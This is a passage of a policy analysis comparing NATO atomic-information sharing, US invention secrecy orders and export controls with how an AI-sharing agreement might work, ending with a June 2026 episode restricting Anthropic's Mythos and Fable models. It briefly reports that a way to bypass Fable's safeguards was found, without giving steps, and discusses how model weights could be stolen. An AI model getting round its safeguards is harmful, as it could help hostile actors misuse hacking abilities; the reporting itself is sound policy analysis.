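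The earlier limits on sharing became awkward once the allies had American equipment for delivering nuclear weapons. Johnson (1964), in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement on Exchange of Atomic Information*, explained that the new agreement would widen the types of information the United States could share, so that allies could use that equipment effectively, and would let member countries receive information that had previously gone only to NATO itself. He also thought the agreement would strengthen NATO's cohesion by meeting the allies' wish to contribute to nuclear defense.

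| | 1955 agreement | 1964 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers | NATO bodies | NATO bodies and member states |
| Permitted purposes | Defense plans; training; assessing enemies | The same three, plus developing compatible delivery systems |
| Transfers ruled out | Atomic weapons and special nuclear material | Atomic weapons, their non-nuclear parts, and non-nuclear parts of weapons systems involving Restricted Data |
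| Reports to the United States | From time to time, with a list of people holding certain information | Every year, with a count of documents |
| New NATO members | Covered once they notify the United States that they are bound | Must sign, with no clause on accession |
| Duration | As long as the North Atlantic Treaty | Until all parties agree to end it or another agreement replaces it |

The older agreement handled new members better. It barred sharing atomic information with a new ally's citizens and employees until the ally accepted the agreement, and then it took effect for that ally automatically. The 1964 drafters left this clause out, which is one reason the Pentagon sends each new member's signature to Congress. The founders of an AI project should include a similar clause, although it might not remove the need for American approval.

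The 1964 agreement took effect on March 12, 1965, when West Germany became the last of NATO's fifteen members to give notice that it accepted the terms. The Dutch Treaty Database now lists 31 parties, every NATO member except North Macedonia. France is a party even though it is the only ally outside the Nuclear Planning Group, where members decide nuclear policy, according to WAM's *NATO approves update of nuclear capabilities* (2026). An AI body could likewise let a state receive secret test results without giving it a vote on how the body uses its models.

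### What the United States may share

Article III of the 1964 agreement allows the United States to share information needed for the same four military purposes listed in section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act, including defense planning and the development of compatible delivery systems. The US government decides which information is necessary. It also decides what the agreement covers, because "atomic information" means whatever it has designated as Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data.

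The technical annex lists thirteen types of information for these purposes. The table pairs some of them with material that an AI agreement might cover.

| Atomic information in the annex | Rough AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Numbers, locations, types and yields of weapons available to NATO | Which models NATO can call on, where they run and what they can do |
| Effects of explosions on buildings, equipment and people | Test results showing how much damage a model could help someone cause |
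| Enemy capabilities for atomic warfare | Assessments of rival states' models |
| Duties of maintenance, assembly, delivery and launch crews | Operating manuals and staff training |
| What makes a weapon compatible with its delivery vehicle | Specifications for connecting a model to NATO's software |
| Safety features, and recovery after an accident | Filters, shutdown procedures and plans for handling incidents |

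Most of the list would help someone plan for, carry, use or survive a nuclear weapon, but little of it would help them build one. An AI agreement on the same pattern would cover test results and operating instructions but leave out training code and research on new methods. It would suit a NATO command that only used models, but would be nearly useless to a joint laboratory set up to build them.

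Under the annex's final provision, the United States will not use the agreement to share information on military reactors, naval nuclear propulsion or other military applications of atomic energy. An ally that wants help with a nuclear submarine has to negotiate a separate agreement, as Article VIII allows. An AI agreement could likewise permanently exclude a few subjects, such as methods for automating AI research. Officials could then approve everything else faster, because they wouldn't have to worry that each release was a step toward sharing the most sensitive material.

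The last item on the list covers any other information that American authorities consider necessary for supporting NATO, provided the Atomic Energy Act allows the transfer. This lets the United States add new types of information without renegotiating the agreement. An AI agreement would need a similar way to add information, because nobody can list in advance what will matter about models in ten years. The other NATO members can't use the clause to add items or demand information.

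### Why weights don't fit the line between information and weapons

Article IV rules out any transfer of atomic weapons or their parts. When President Obama sent Congress the agreement for Croatia, he said it permitted the transfer of information, "not weapons, nuclear material, or equipment".

This line works because a description of a nuclear weapon isn't enough to build one. An air force that learns a bomb's weight, shape and fuzing can adapt an aircraft to carry it, but to make the bomb it would need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, specialized factories and probably several years. The United States can therefore share a good deal of information while keeping physical control of the weapons. Even if a document leaks, whoever obtains it would still have to do most of the work of building a weapon.

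A file of model weights is both information and, in effect, equipment. It consists of numbers that someone could in principle print out, but it becomes a working model once loaded onto suitable computers, which a government can buy or rent. If lawyers treated weights as information, an AI version of Article IV would hold almost nothing back, whereas treating them as equipment would let the United States share papers about a model but never the model itself.

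Drafters could settle the matter by classifying all model weights as equipment. This would be closest to Article IV's purpose and easy to apply. But it would treat a small model that sorts satellite images the same way as one that can attack a power grid, and the allies could reasonably object to protecting a harmless tool as strictly as a bomb.

They could instead sort models by capability. A committee might clear models below a set level of cyber or biological capability for transfer and forbid the rest. That is more sensible than a rule based on file type, but testers can miss capabilities, and a receiver could push a cleared model above the limit within a few months by training it further. The agreement would have to restrict further training as well as the transfer, and give someone the right to check.

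A closer parallel would be to withhold a part that the receiver can't easily replace, as the United States does with nuclear material. For a model, that part might be the computers it runs on or the keys that decrypt its weights. The receiver could then use the model, and even store an encrypted copy, without being able to run it independently. This protection would have to withstand a government with skilled engineers and plenty of time, which is much harder than stopping an ordinary thief.

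Article IV could also affect the transfer of an AI model under the present agreement, because its ban covers non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons systems if they involve Restricted Data. Suppose the Pentagon trained a model on Restricted Data about arming and fuzing and wanted to install it in allied aircraft that carry American bombs. Software that runs inside such a system is arguably a part of it, even though the same software on an office computer would look like information. The ban would be much less likely to cover a planning model for NATO headquarters. A lawyer would want to settle whether the ban applies before the engineers chose where to install the model.

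Under Article VII, recipients are responsible for how they use the information, and the provider gives no warranty. This is reasonable for a table of blast effects, which NATO specialists can check against other sources. The rule is harsher for recipients of an AI model, because the model's errors may appear only in unusual conditions and recipients may lack the training data or test records that would explain them. An AI agreement could keep the rule but require the provider to disclose known faults.

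### Who may read it and where it may go

Information under the agreement can travel by several routes, with different rules for each:

- NATO may pass American atomic information to member states that need it for NATO missions, unless the United States says otherwise.
- A member state may pass what it receives to NATO.
- A member state may pass it to another member only if the United States authorizes this.
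- Nobody may pass it to unauthorized people or beyond the receiver's jurisdiction, apart from these permitted exchanges.

Article VI lets the United States override the normal arrangements by limiting how widely any item is shared, naming the categories of people who may read it, and adding any other restrictions it thinks necessary. In a 2013 memorandum published by the White House, the Secretary of Defense concluded that the United States "can, and must" use these powers to keep atomic information from any NATO member that has not joined the agreement.

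The security annex further restricts who may read atomic information. Nobody is entitled to it by rank, appointment or clearance alone. Citizens of any NATO member state may read NATO's own copies if they have the right clearance and their work requires it, but only a country's own citizens may read the copies that country holds. A Belgian engineer working for the Dutch defense ministry therefore couldn't read the Dutch copy of a document, although she might be able to read NATO's copy if she had a different job.

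Limiting access to named readers would be fairly easy for an AI model that runs on well-controlled computers, because the operator can give each user an account and cut off access the same day. The limit on jurisdiction would cause more trouble. If Luxembourg received a model and ran it in a rented data center in Germany, it would be sending the weights to another member state, which under terms like these would require American permission. Even a backup copy could break the rule if a cloud company automatically stored it abroad. The nationality rule would be an even greater burden, because few small countries could staff a whole AI team with their own cleared citizens.

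### Copying, counting and inspecting

The security annex sets out a cycle of records and checks:

1. The United States tells NATO's Secretary General enough about each written communication to identify it, so the organization has its own record of what arrived.
2. Receivers keep a log of every Secret and Top Secret document, and of any document with special restrictions.
3. Nobody may copy a Secret or Top Secret document without prior American approval, except in an emergency, when they must tell the United States as fast as possible. Translations and extracts count as copies.
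4. By March 31 each year, every receiver reports which documents it got in the previous calendar year and where they went. It also certifies that it has physically counted all the atomic documents it holds, and explains any that are missing.
5. NATO security staff inspect every receiver at least once every twelve months and report within thirty days. The Secretary General sends a copy to the United States, and the receiver has thirty days to describe how it has corrected any faults.

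American security teams may also visit NATO's agencies and the national agencies that protect the documents, to see their practices and judge whether their security systems are adequate and comparable. They visit national agencies in cooperation with the host government, and NATO, not the United States, has the power to inspect. This is a useful compromise for an AI body, because a government may accept an inspector from an organization it belongs to more readily than one from Washington.

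Like NATO's ordinary registry counts, the yearly count cannot rule out that someone copied a document. Even in 1964, a spy could photograph a paper document and put it back. But a single copy of a model's weights exposes the whole model, whereas a spy who wanted a whole paper archive would have to return many times and risk being caught each time.

The problem is worse because copying is fast. At one gigabit per second, a common office network speed, someone could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. A thief who did this just after an annual inspection could use the model for almost a year before the next one. Even a daily count would miss the theft, because the original file would still be intact.

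The rule on copying is also hard to apply. Running a large model creates many copies of its weights, and engineers save more versions when they compress it or train it on new data. The receiver would need American approval hundreds of times a week if each of these counted as a reproduction, and the rule would be meaningless if none did. The annex also requires an extract to carry the highest classification of the paragraphs it came from, which works for a report with marked paragraphs but not for a model's answer.

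An AI agreement could serve the same purpose as these rules by controlling the computers that hold a model's weights. The country sharing the model would approve a fixed list of computers and let engineers copy the weights freely among them. Inspectors would check that the list was complete, that no other machine could connect to those computers, and that records of outgoing traffic showed no transfer large enough to contain the weights. An automatic limit on outgoing data could stop a theft while it was happening, which counting copies cannot do. The limit wouldn't prevent someone from carrying out a drive, so the old rules on guards, locked rooms and searches would still matter.

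The inspection rule shows the risk of putting technical details in a treaty. In June 1998 the parties agreed a protocol that would replace the fixed twelve-month interval between inspections with one set by the North Atlantic Council. Every party must accept the change before it takes effect, according to the text in Likumi.lv's *Protocol Amending the Security Annex to the Agreement* (1998), from Latvia's legal database. Verdragenbank's *Protocol amending the Security Annex to the Agreement*, from the Dutch treaty register, shows ratifications by 21 of the 31 parties and no date of entry into force. The United States signed in December 1999, but the register lists no American ratification.

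After 28 years, the parties have therefore still not finished amending one sentence. The delay probably does little harm to paper archives, but an AI agreement with the same amendment rule could end up requiring defenses designed for computers that went out of use decades earlier. Its drafters should state the aim in the treaty, for instance that no one can remove the model weights without detection, and let a technical committee revise the methods by majority vote.

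### Who may use later inventions

Under Article VII, a receiver that makes an invention or discovery "resulting from possession" of American atomic information must make the invention available to the US government for defense purposes without charge. The duty also covers people under the receiver's jurisdiction, which would include its companies and universities. The receiver must protect the invention under the same security terms as the original information.

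The clause lets the United States use the invention for defense but does not give it ownership or a right to sell the invention, and the parties must still agree on the practical arrangements. The clause serves a fair purpose, because without it an ally could patent an improvement based on an American secret and charge the United States to use it.

The clause probably had a modest effect in the nuclear setting. An officer who knows a bomb's yield and the damage it causes is unlikely to build an industry on that knowledge. If a receiver invented something, such as a better bomb rack, officials could usually tell which American document it drew on.

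AI research builds on itself much more quickly. Suppose the United States gives a joint laboratory a secret method that makes training cheaper. In the first year, a French engineer there improves the method. In the second, a Dutch colleague uses the improvement to design a new kind of model. In the third, a company that has hired her applies the design to medical imaging. Each step arguably results from possession of the American method, so the United States could claim free use of all three for defense, and the company might have to keep its product's design secret.

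A shared model would extend the clause further. If a laboratory's staff used it every day to write code and suggest experiments, almost everything the laboratory produced could be said to result from possession of the model's weights. The laboratory would find it very hard to prove that a particular idea came from elsewhere. One member would then have rights in nearly all the others' later research, including work they had paid for themselves.

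The security duty could do more damage than the free use. A university might accept the Pentagon using its discovery, but not a permanent ban on its scientists publishing it. Good researchers would avoid the project, or governments would keep their best people away from the American material so that the clause didn't apply to their work, and either response would defeat the purpose of sharing.

Drafters could narrow the clause by applying it only to direct improvements on a listed method, and only for a few years. Each member could record its existing research before the first transfer, so that nobody could later claim it came from the shared material. The members could also make the right mutual, giving every contributor free use, for defense, of what the others built on its secrets. Article II already moves in that direction by providing that other members' atomic information will be shared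 on the same or similar terms, though it leaves those terms to later agreements.

A mutual clause still wouldn't benefit members equally. A country with large AI companies and a large defense budget could make full use of a free license to everything, while Estonia or Portugal could use only part of it. Small members might reasonably ask for something more useful, such as guaranteed access to the finished models.

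### When the agreement ends

Article X keeps the agreement in force until every party agrees to end it or another agreement replaces it. Each party must continue to safeguard the information it received even after the agreement ends. Article XI likewise kept everything shared under the 1955 agreement protected by bringing it under the new terms.

This surviving duty is easy to carry over to AI and clearly worth copying. But the article only requires parties to safeguard the information. It doesn't cover whether they may keep using it after the agreement ends or must return their copies. An old table of bomb yields would be of limited use to a former partner, but a model could stay useful for years. An AI agreement should therefore end the right to run the model when the agreement ends, and require the receiver to delete the weights and any versions trained from them. Nobody could fully verify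 the deletion, for the same reason that nobody can count copies.

The agreement has no procedure for one state to leave. The United States can stop sharing with an ally that no longer contributes substantially to the common defense, because Article I makes this contribution a condition of sharing. The agreement doesn't specify what would then happen to documents the ally already holds, beyond the general duty to protect them. This gap is too large to leave to goodwill when the shared material is model weights.

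### One giver and thirty receivers

The parties have very unequal rights. The US government decides whether sharing poses an unreasonable risk, what the others need, what counts as atomic information, who may read each item and whether anyone may copy or declassify it. Cooperation must follow American law, so Congress can narrow the arrangement without asking the other thirty parties. In return, the United States must share information, but only what it has judged necessary.

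The other members also decide how much to share, providing their atomic information only "to the extent they deem necessary". This discretion matters mainly to Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, because most of the others have little atomic information to withhold. Article VIII leaves bilateral agreements untouched, so the United States can give a close partner more than it gives the alliance.

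Sixteen more countries have nevertheless signed the text since 1965. They had little room to bargain, since the alternative was to take part in nuclear planning without knowing what the weapons could do. The 2013 submission for Croatia described the agreement as giving each member the same standing on nuclear matters as the other parties. This mostly means equality with the other countries that receive information, which still matters to a small ally that would otherwise depend on what its larger neighbors chose to pass on.

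The Atomic Energy Act required some of these terms, including the finding on risk and the ban on onward transfer. No similar statute covers an AI model that contains no nuclear information. The United States might well ask for the same powers over such a model, but its negotiators couldn't tell the allies that the Act required them.

The balance would also be different if several members contributed. In 1964 one country supplied nearly all the information, so it made some sense for that country to control it. In a joint AI project, the United States might supply the first model, Norway sonar data, France engineers and Canada a data center. The other three would be unlikely to accept a rule that let the United States alone decide who could use the result.

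### Whether an AI agreement should copy it

Much of the case for copying the agreement comes from its practical record. It has been in force since 1965, has grown from 15 parties to 31 without a change to its main articles, and sets the same security rules for all of them. A negotiator who started from this text would have wording that American officials know and Congress has reviewed several times. The agreement also shows that a government can share very sensitive information with an organization and still control who reads it.

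That record is weaker evidence about security. The annual reports go to the Secretary General and the US government, and the public can't see how many documents went missing or how many inspections found serious faults. The agreement may have protected its secrets very well, or the parties may have kept it despite some losses. Its survival shows that the members found it politically useful, but a new AI body shouldn't assume that the same rules would stop a capable spy.

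The strongest reason against copying the agreement whole is that the parts that fit AI worst would also do the most harm if they failed. A poor rule on markings would be a nuisance, but a rule that let a dangerous model through as mere "information", or an inspection that certified a stolen model as safe, could do irreversible damage. The inventions clause would do a different kind of harm by discouraging the research that the project was set up to do.

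An AI agreement could therefore adopt, almost unchanged, the duty to protect information after the agreement ends, the need-to-know rule and the separate record of each transfer. Article IV would need a new test based on what the receiver could do with the model, and the inventions clause would need to be narrow and mutual.

Article VI, the power to restrict readers, is harder to judge. It is the main reason the United States could share with so many countries at once, and an American government would probably insist on it for a model it had built alone. But if several members built a model together and each had this power, any one of them could lock out the rest. The founders could avoid this by agreeing on the permitted users before training starts, and allowing later exclusions only for a stated security reason that the other members could review.

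## Inventions under a secrecy order

The government usually can't classify a training method that a company developed with its own money. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials keep the method secret, but only if the company applies for a patent. The application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. Normally the description becomes public and the inventor gets exclusive rights for a limited time in return, but a secrecy order stops the description from being published.

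Congress first allowed secrecy orders during the First World War and revived them in the Second. Nestor explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) that the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and opened the files. The 1951 Act kept the orders in force and let officials issue new ones in peacetime.

### From application to order

The process has five steps:

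1. Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) compare each application with a list of sensitive technologies and send possible matches to the agencies concerned, usually in the Defense Department.
2. The agency judges the harm. If the government has a property interest in the invention, it is enough that disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security, according to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. For a purely private invention, the agency must conclude that disclosure would be detrimental.
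3. If the agency asks for an order, the Commissioner for Patents must issue it.
4. The USPTO goes on examining the application but doesn't publish it or grant a patent.
5. The order lasts up to a year. The agency can have it renewed for a year at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals.

An AI company can't easily predict whether its patent application will match an entry on the list. The last edition the government released in readable form dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons. Nestor found that later editions were almost entirely redacted.

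Orders also differ in strictness, and the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the owner use the invention widely and apply for patents in certain countries. A stricter type requires the owner to treat the application like any other classified document. The USPTO uses the third type, a general order, when neither of the others fits.

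Anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention without permission faces up to a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. The USPTO can also treat the invention as abandoned, which ends any claim to compensation, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. Because the criminal penalty requires knowledge of the order, a rival that independently discovers the same method could publish it. The company under the order would still have to keep quiet until the agency agreed to lift it.

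Secrecy orders can last much longer in wartime or during a national emergency. According to a 1980 report to the U.S. Congress, President Truman's emergency proclamation of December 1950 kept orders in force without review until March 1979.

The Act also requires a person who makes an invention in the United States to get a license before applying for a patent abroad. An American application counts as a request for this license, and the USPTO expects about 7,000 petitions a year from people who want a license quickly without filing at home first. If a joint laboratory in Paris had a team in California, the laboratory would need an American license before filing in France for anything that team invented in California, even if France had paid for the work.

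### How many orders are in force

FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the USPTO's official figures through fiscal year 2024.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 6 |
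| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 40 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new secrecy orders in 2024. The NSA requested two, after none in the previous four years. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) reports that the total had reached 6,543 by February 2026 and counts 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal year 2025.

These numbers are tiny compared with the roughly half a million patent applications the United States receives each year. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who already expect secrecy. A commercial AI company that applied for a patent would therefore be unlikely to receive an order, although the risk would be greater for a method with an obvious military use.

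### Davida and Nicolai

The closest precedents for secrecy over an AI method are two cryptography cases from 1978. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The secrecy order he received threatened him with prison but didn't explain why the invention was secret, how long the secrecy would last or whether he could appeal, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) attributes the order to the NSA. Another federal agency, the National Science Foundation, had partly funded the research.

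Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle built the Phasorphone, an inexpensive voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that they applied for a patent in October 1977 and received an unexplained secrecy order in April 1978, when several companies were already interested in the product.

NSA staff disagreed about whether to classify Nicolai's device. According to agency records quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the research directorate nor the directorate responsible for protecting American communications wanted to classify it. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, thought that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". But the operations directorate argued for secrecy.

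Both inventors protested, and the press reported the cases widely. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October. Neither inventor had to win in court, so the cases set no legal limit on orders against algorithms. They suggest that inventors who protest publicly can get an order lifted faster than by appealing.

Rosenblum's argument would apply to much of AI. If a patent application combined well-known techniques for training language models, a secrecy order would hide little from foreign laboratories that had read the papers describing those techniques. A secrecy order would make more sense for a new method that nobody outside the company had come close to finding.

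### Compensation and court challenges

An inventor can ask the agency behind a secrecy order to pay for losses the secrecy causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

Losses are hard to prove because an inventor can't show a secret product to customers or investors. In *Constant v. United States*, the inventor could claim for lost financing and licensing deals but recovered nothing at trial because the evidence was speculative. But Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic settled with the Air Force for $63,000 in December 2015 over their system for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy*.

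An AI company might have an even weaker claim. If it had always meant to keep its method from competitors, and the order still let it use the method in its own products, the company would have lost little beyond the patent and any license fees.

The Damnjanovics also argued that the order had violated their right to free speech. The court refused to hear that claim because the Air Force had already lifted the order. If an inventor sues while the order is still in force, the government may invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court and can end the case. Nestor thinks some private inventors could have a strong constitutional argument, but no court has ruled on it.

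### Taking a secret invention abroad

International cooperation may still be possible under a secrecy order. The owner can petition the USPTO for a permit to disclose the invention, for example to named engineers at a joint laboratory, and the USPTO passes the petition to the responsible defense agency for a decision. The USPTO expects only about 20 petitions a year to disclose an invention or modify an order, and about five to lift an order.

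Two NATO agreements cover what happens after the United States gives permission. The older one, the *Agreement for the Mutual Safeguarding of Secrecy of Inventions Relating to Defence*, dates from September 1960. It addresses the risk that inventors could lose their rights in allied countries because a secrecy order at home usually prevents them from seeking patents abroad.

Under the agreement, the government that first receives the patent application is the "originating Government". If it imposes secrecy and then allows the inventor to file in another member state, that state must keep the invention secret too. Only the originating government can have the secrecy lifted. It must first give the other governments six weeks' notice and take account of their objections as far as possible.

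The inventor can seek patent rights in several countries but may receive no money. The receiving state may require the inventor first to waive any claim for losses due solely to secrecy there. Because the waiver covers only those losses, the inventor could still have a claim if that state's armed forces use the invention.

The inventor also comes under the receiving state's secrecy law. In Britain, for instance, officials can restrict an invention that might endanger national security or public safety, and withdrawing the application doesn't end the restriction, according to Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish*.

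The founders of a joint AI project should specify in the project agreement where to file patent applications first, rather than leave the choice to chance. If the project's French and American engineers filed first in Paris, France would become the originating government and would decide when the secrecy ended.

States use such arrangements, but rarely. Official figures show nine new American secrecy orders of foreign origin in 2024 and none in the previous four years. Some may have come through bilateral agreements, which the United States also has with countries outside NATO, such as Japan, Australia and South Korea.

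The NATO Agreement on the Communication of Technical Information for Defence Purposes, signed in October 1970, is more useful for AI because it doesn't depend on a patent application. It covers technical information that is detailed enough to use, useful in industry, and known only to its owner and people the owner has told in confidence. Its examples include inventions, know-how and data. A training recipe would qualify, and model weights probably would too.

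| | 1960 agreement | 1970 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Inventions in patent applications that a member has made secret | Proprietary technical information shared for defense |
| Who can receive it | Member governments | Member governments and NATO's civilian and military bodies |
| What the receiver must do | Impose secrecy and keep it until the originating government asks to lift it | Follow the giver's conditions, prevent unauthorized use and give equal security |
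| What the owner gets | A chance to seek patents abroad, possibly without compensation for secrecy | Compensation for damage from unauthorized disclosure or use |

Under the 1970 agreement, a government that misuses a company's method must pay compensation under its own law. A NATO body must do so under the law of the country where it has its headquarters, unless the parties agree otherwise. If NATO's military headquarters in Belgium passed an American company's model weights to an unauthorized contractor, Belgian law would normally determine the compensation.

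Theft is a more difficult case because the duty to compensate applies only to disclosure or use by the receiver, or by someone to whom the receiver disclosed the information. A spy who copied the weights would be neither, so the company would have to argue that the receiver's careless security amounted to disclosure. A company with a valuable model should ask for a contract that explicitly covers theft.

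The agreement doesn't require anyone to share information or override a secrecy order. It covers NATO's newest members, Finland and Sweden. It took effect for Finland in April 2024, according to the Dutch government's treaty database's *NATO Agreement on the communication of technical information for defence purposes*, and for Sweden that August, according to the Swedish foreign ministry's *Natos avtal om överföring av teknisk information för försvarsändamål* (2024). But it excludes information relating to atomic energy, so it wouldn't help anyone share an AI system for designing reactors.

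### Nuclear inventions

Sections 151 and 152 of the Atomic Energy Act contain separate patent rules, which WIPO's *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities* lists alongside the Invention Secrecy Act. Nobody can get an American patent on an invention that is useful only in an atomic weapon. The Act revoked existing patents of this kind and provided for compensation to their owners. An invention that also has civilian uses can be patented, but the patent gives its owner no rights over the invention's use in atomic weapons.

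Section 151 also requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy to report it to the government within 180 days of recognizing that use, unless they describe it in a patent application in that time. If a company's engineers used an AI model to develop a cheaper way to enrich uranium, they would have to report the method even if they chose not to patent it. The method might also be Restricted Data from the start.

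Under section 152, the U.S. government normally owns nuclear inventions made under Energy Department contracts, though it can waive that right. If a joint project did such work for a national laboratory, the U.S. government could own the results even though it was only one of the project's members. The ATOMAL agreement's inventions clause is milder because it doesn't transfer ownership.

### Why few AI methods would receive an order

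No secrecy order on an AI invention is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the official figures don't sort orders by technology and recipients can't describe their inventions. FAS's *Invention Secrecy 2018* (2018) notes that the government hasn't released its current criteria. Some of the Navy's 168 new orders in 2024 could well involve AI for sonar or targeting.

Commercial laboratories will probably receive few secrecy orders, mainly because they can avoid patents. *From Patents to Privacy* (Wright, 2025) explains that AI companies often prefer trade secrets, which need no application and no public description. Much of what gives these companies an advantage, including training data and tuning methods, often isn't patentable, and a patent can take longer to obtain than the technology stays useful. If a company keeps a method to itself, the USPTO never sees it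 and no agency can request an order.

Companies can also publish an invention before applying for a patent. American law generally gives inventors a year after disclosure to apply, and officials are unlikely to impose secrecy on something already public. A laboratory that posted a paper in January and filed in June would probably avoid an order, but foreign governments would have had access to the method for five months.

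Even when an order applies, it may not stop a company from sharing a model that an agency considers dangerous. A patent application for a training method would describe the steps and perhaps the network's design, but it wouldn't normally contain the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a finished model. The order would prevent the company from explaining the method to a foreign partner, but probably not from sending the partner a model trained with that method, unless someone could work out the secret steps by examining the weights.

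In 2012 the USPTO asked the public whether the government should also use secrecy orders to withhold patents that could harm the country's economic security. That standard might have covered a method that mainly gave American AI companies a commercial lead, but the Act still refers only to national security.

A government laboratory that applies for a patent on an already classified method must also obtain a secrecy order under USPTO rules, so it would need permission under both the classification and secrecy-order systems to share the application with an ally. According to *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991), the more important restriction for private companies that never file for a patent is usually export control, which governs software and technical data outside patent applications.

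## Export licenses for models that are not classified

A company that never applies for a patent may still need an export license to share an unclassified model abroad.

### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). They cover most commercial goods, software and technology, including dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. An export is any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, so sending a file to Brussels is an export, just as flying a drive there is.

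A deemed export happens when someone in the United States reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. If a laboratory in California shows controlled training code to a Belgian engineer, the law treats this as an export to Belgium. The EAR also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country.

A license is the government's permission for such a transaction. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and whether a listed item needs a license depends mainly on its destination. Unlisted items usually need a license only for embargoed countries, blacklisted users or forbidden uses such as chemical weapons.

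No entry on the list now covers model weights as such. A January 2025 rule created one for the most advanced models, according to GAO, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the entry on November 19, 2026. A company can therefore probably send an ordinary commercial model to NATO headquarters without a license, unless another entry covers the model or BIS has told the company that it needs a license. The regulations generally do not apply to published weights.

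### When a model falls under the arms regulations

The State Department runs a stricter system, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It covers defense articles, which are the items on the US Munitions List, and technical data about them. Technical data is broadly the information someone needs to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article.

A model that a contractor built to steer a missile is almost certainly a defense article, but a general-purpose model doesn't become one merely because soldiers use it. A commercial model that a contractor has trained further on drawings of a fighter jet's engine is a harder case. If the model can reproduce the drawings, a lawyer should treat its weights as technical data, for the same reason that weights trained on a secret warhead design are probably Restricted Data. A model trained on public textbooks about engines raises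 much less concern, because the ITAR exclude public information and general scientific principles.

The ITAR also treat information under a secrecy order as technical data. An inventor who gets the patent office's permission to share a training method under such an order with a joint laboratory may therefore also need the State Department's approval.

The ITAR cover technical help as well as files. Teaching foreigners to build or operate a defense article is a "defense service" and usually requires a technical assistance agreement, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists separately from a license. American engineers who showed a joint laboratory how to adapt a targeting model would need approval even if they brought no files.

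### The June 2026 restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards against misuse, on June 9, 2026. The company had held Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable and approved its release (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

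On June 12 Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that it needs an export license for a named item or transaction. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Mythos and Fable. The requirement applied to every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

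The department sends such letters fairly regularly, usually to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. In a second letter, on June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to organizations named in an annex. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use it, but Fable remained restricted.

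The department withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

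### The government's reasons and legal grounds

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Amazon had raised the problem, and the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously.

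Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in statute.

The government had some reason for concern about a tool that can write working exploits, and it needn't wait for a successful attack before restricting one. But if rival models could do the same, restricting one company's products would have protected very little. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the blacklisting unlawful,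 according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, but that case didn't decide whether the export letter was valid.

The letter cited two legal grounds:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
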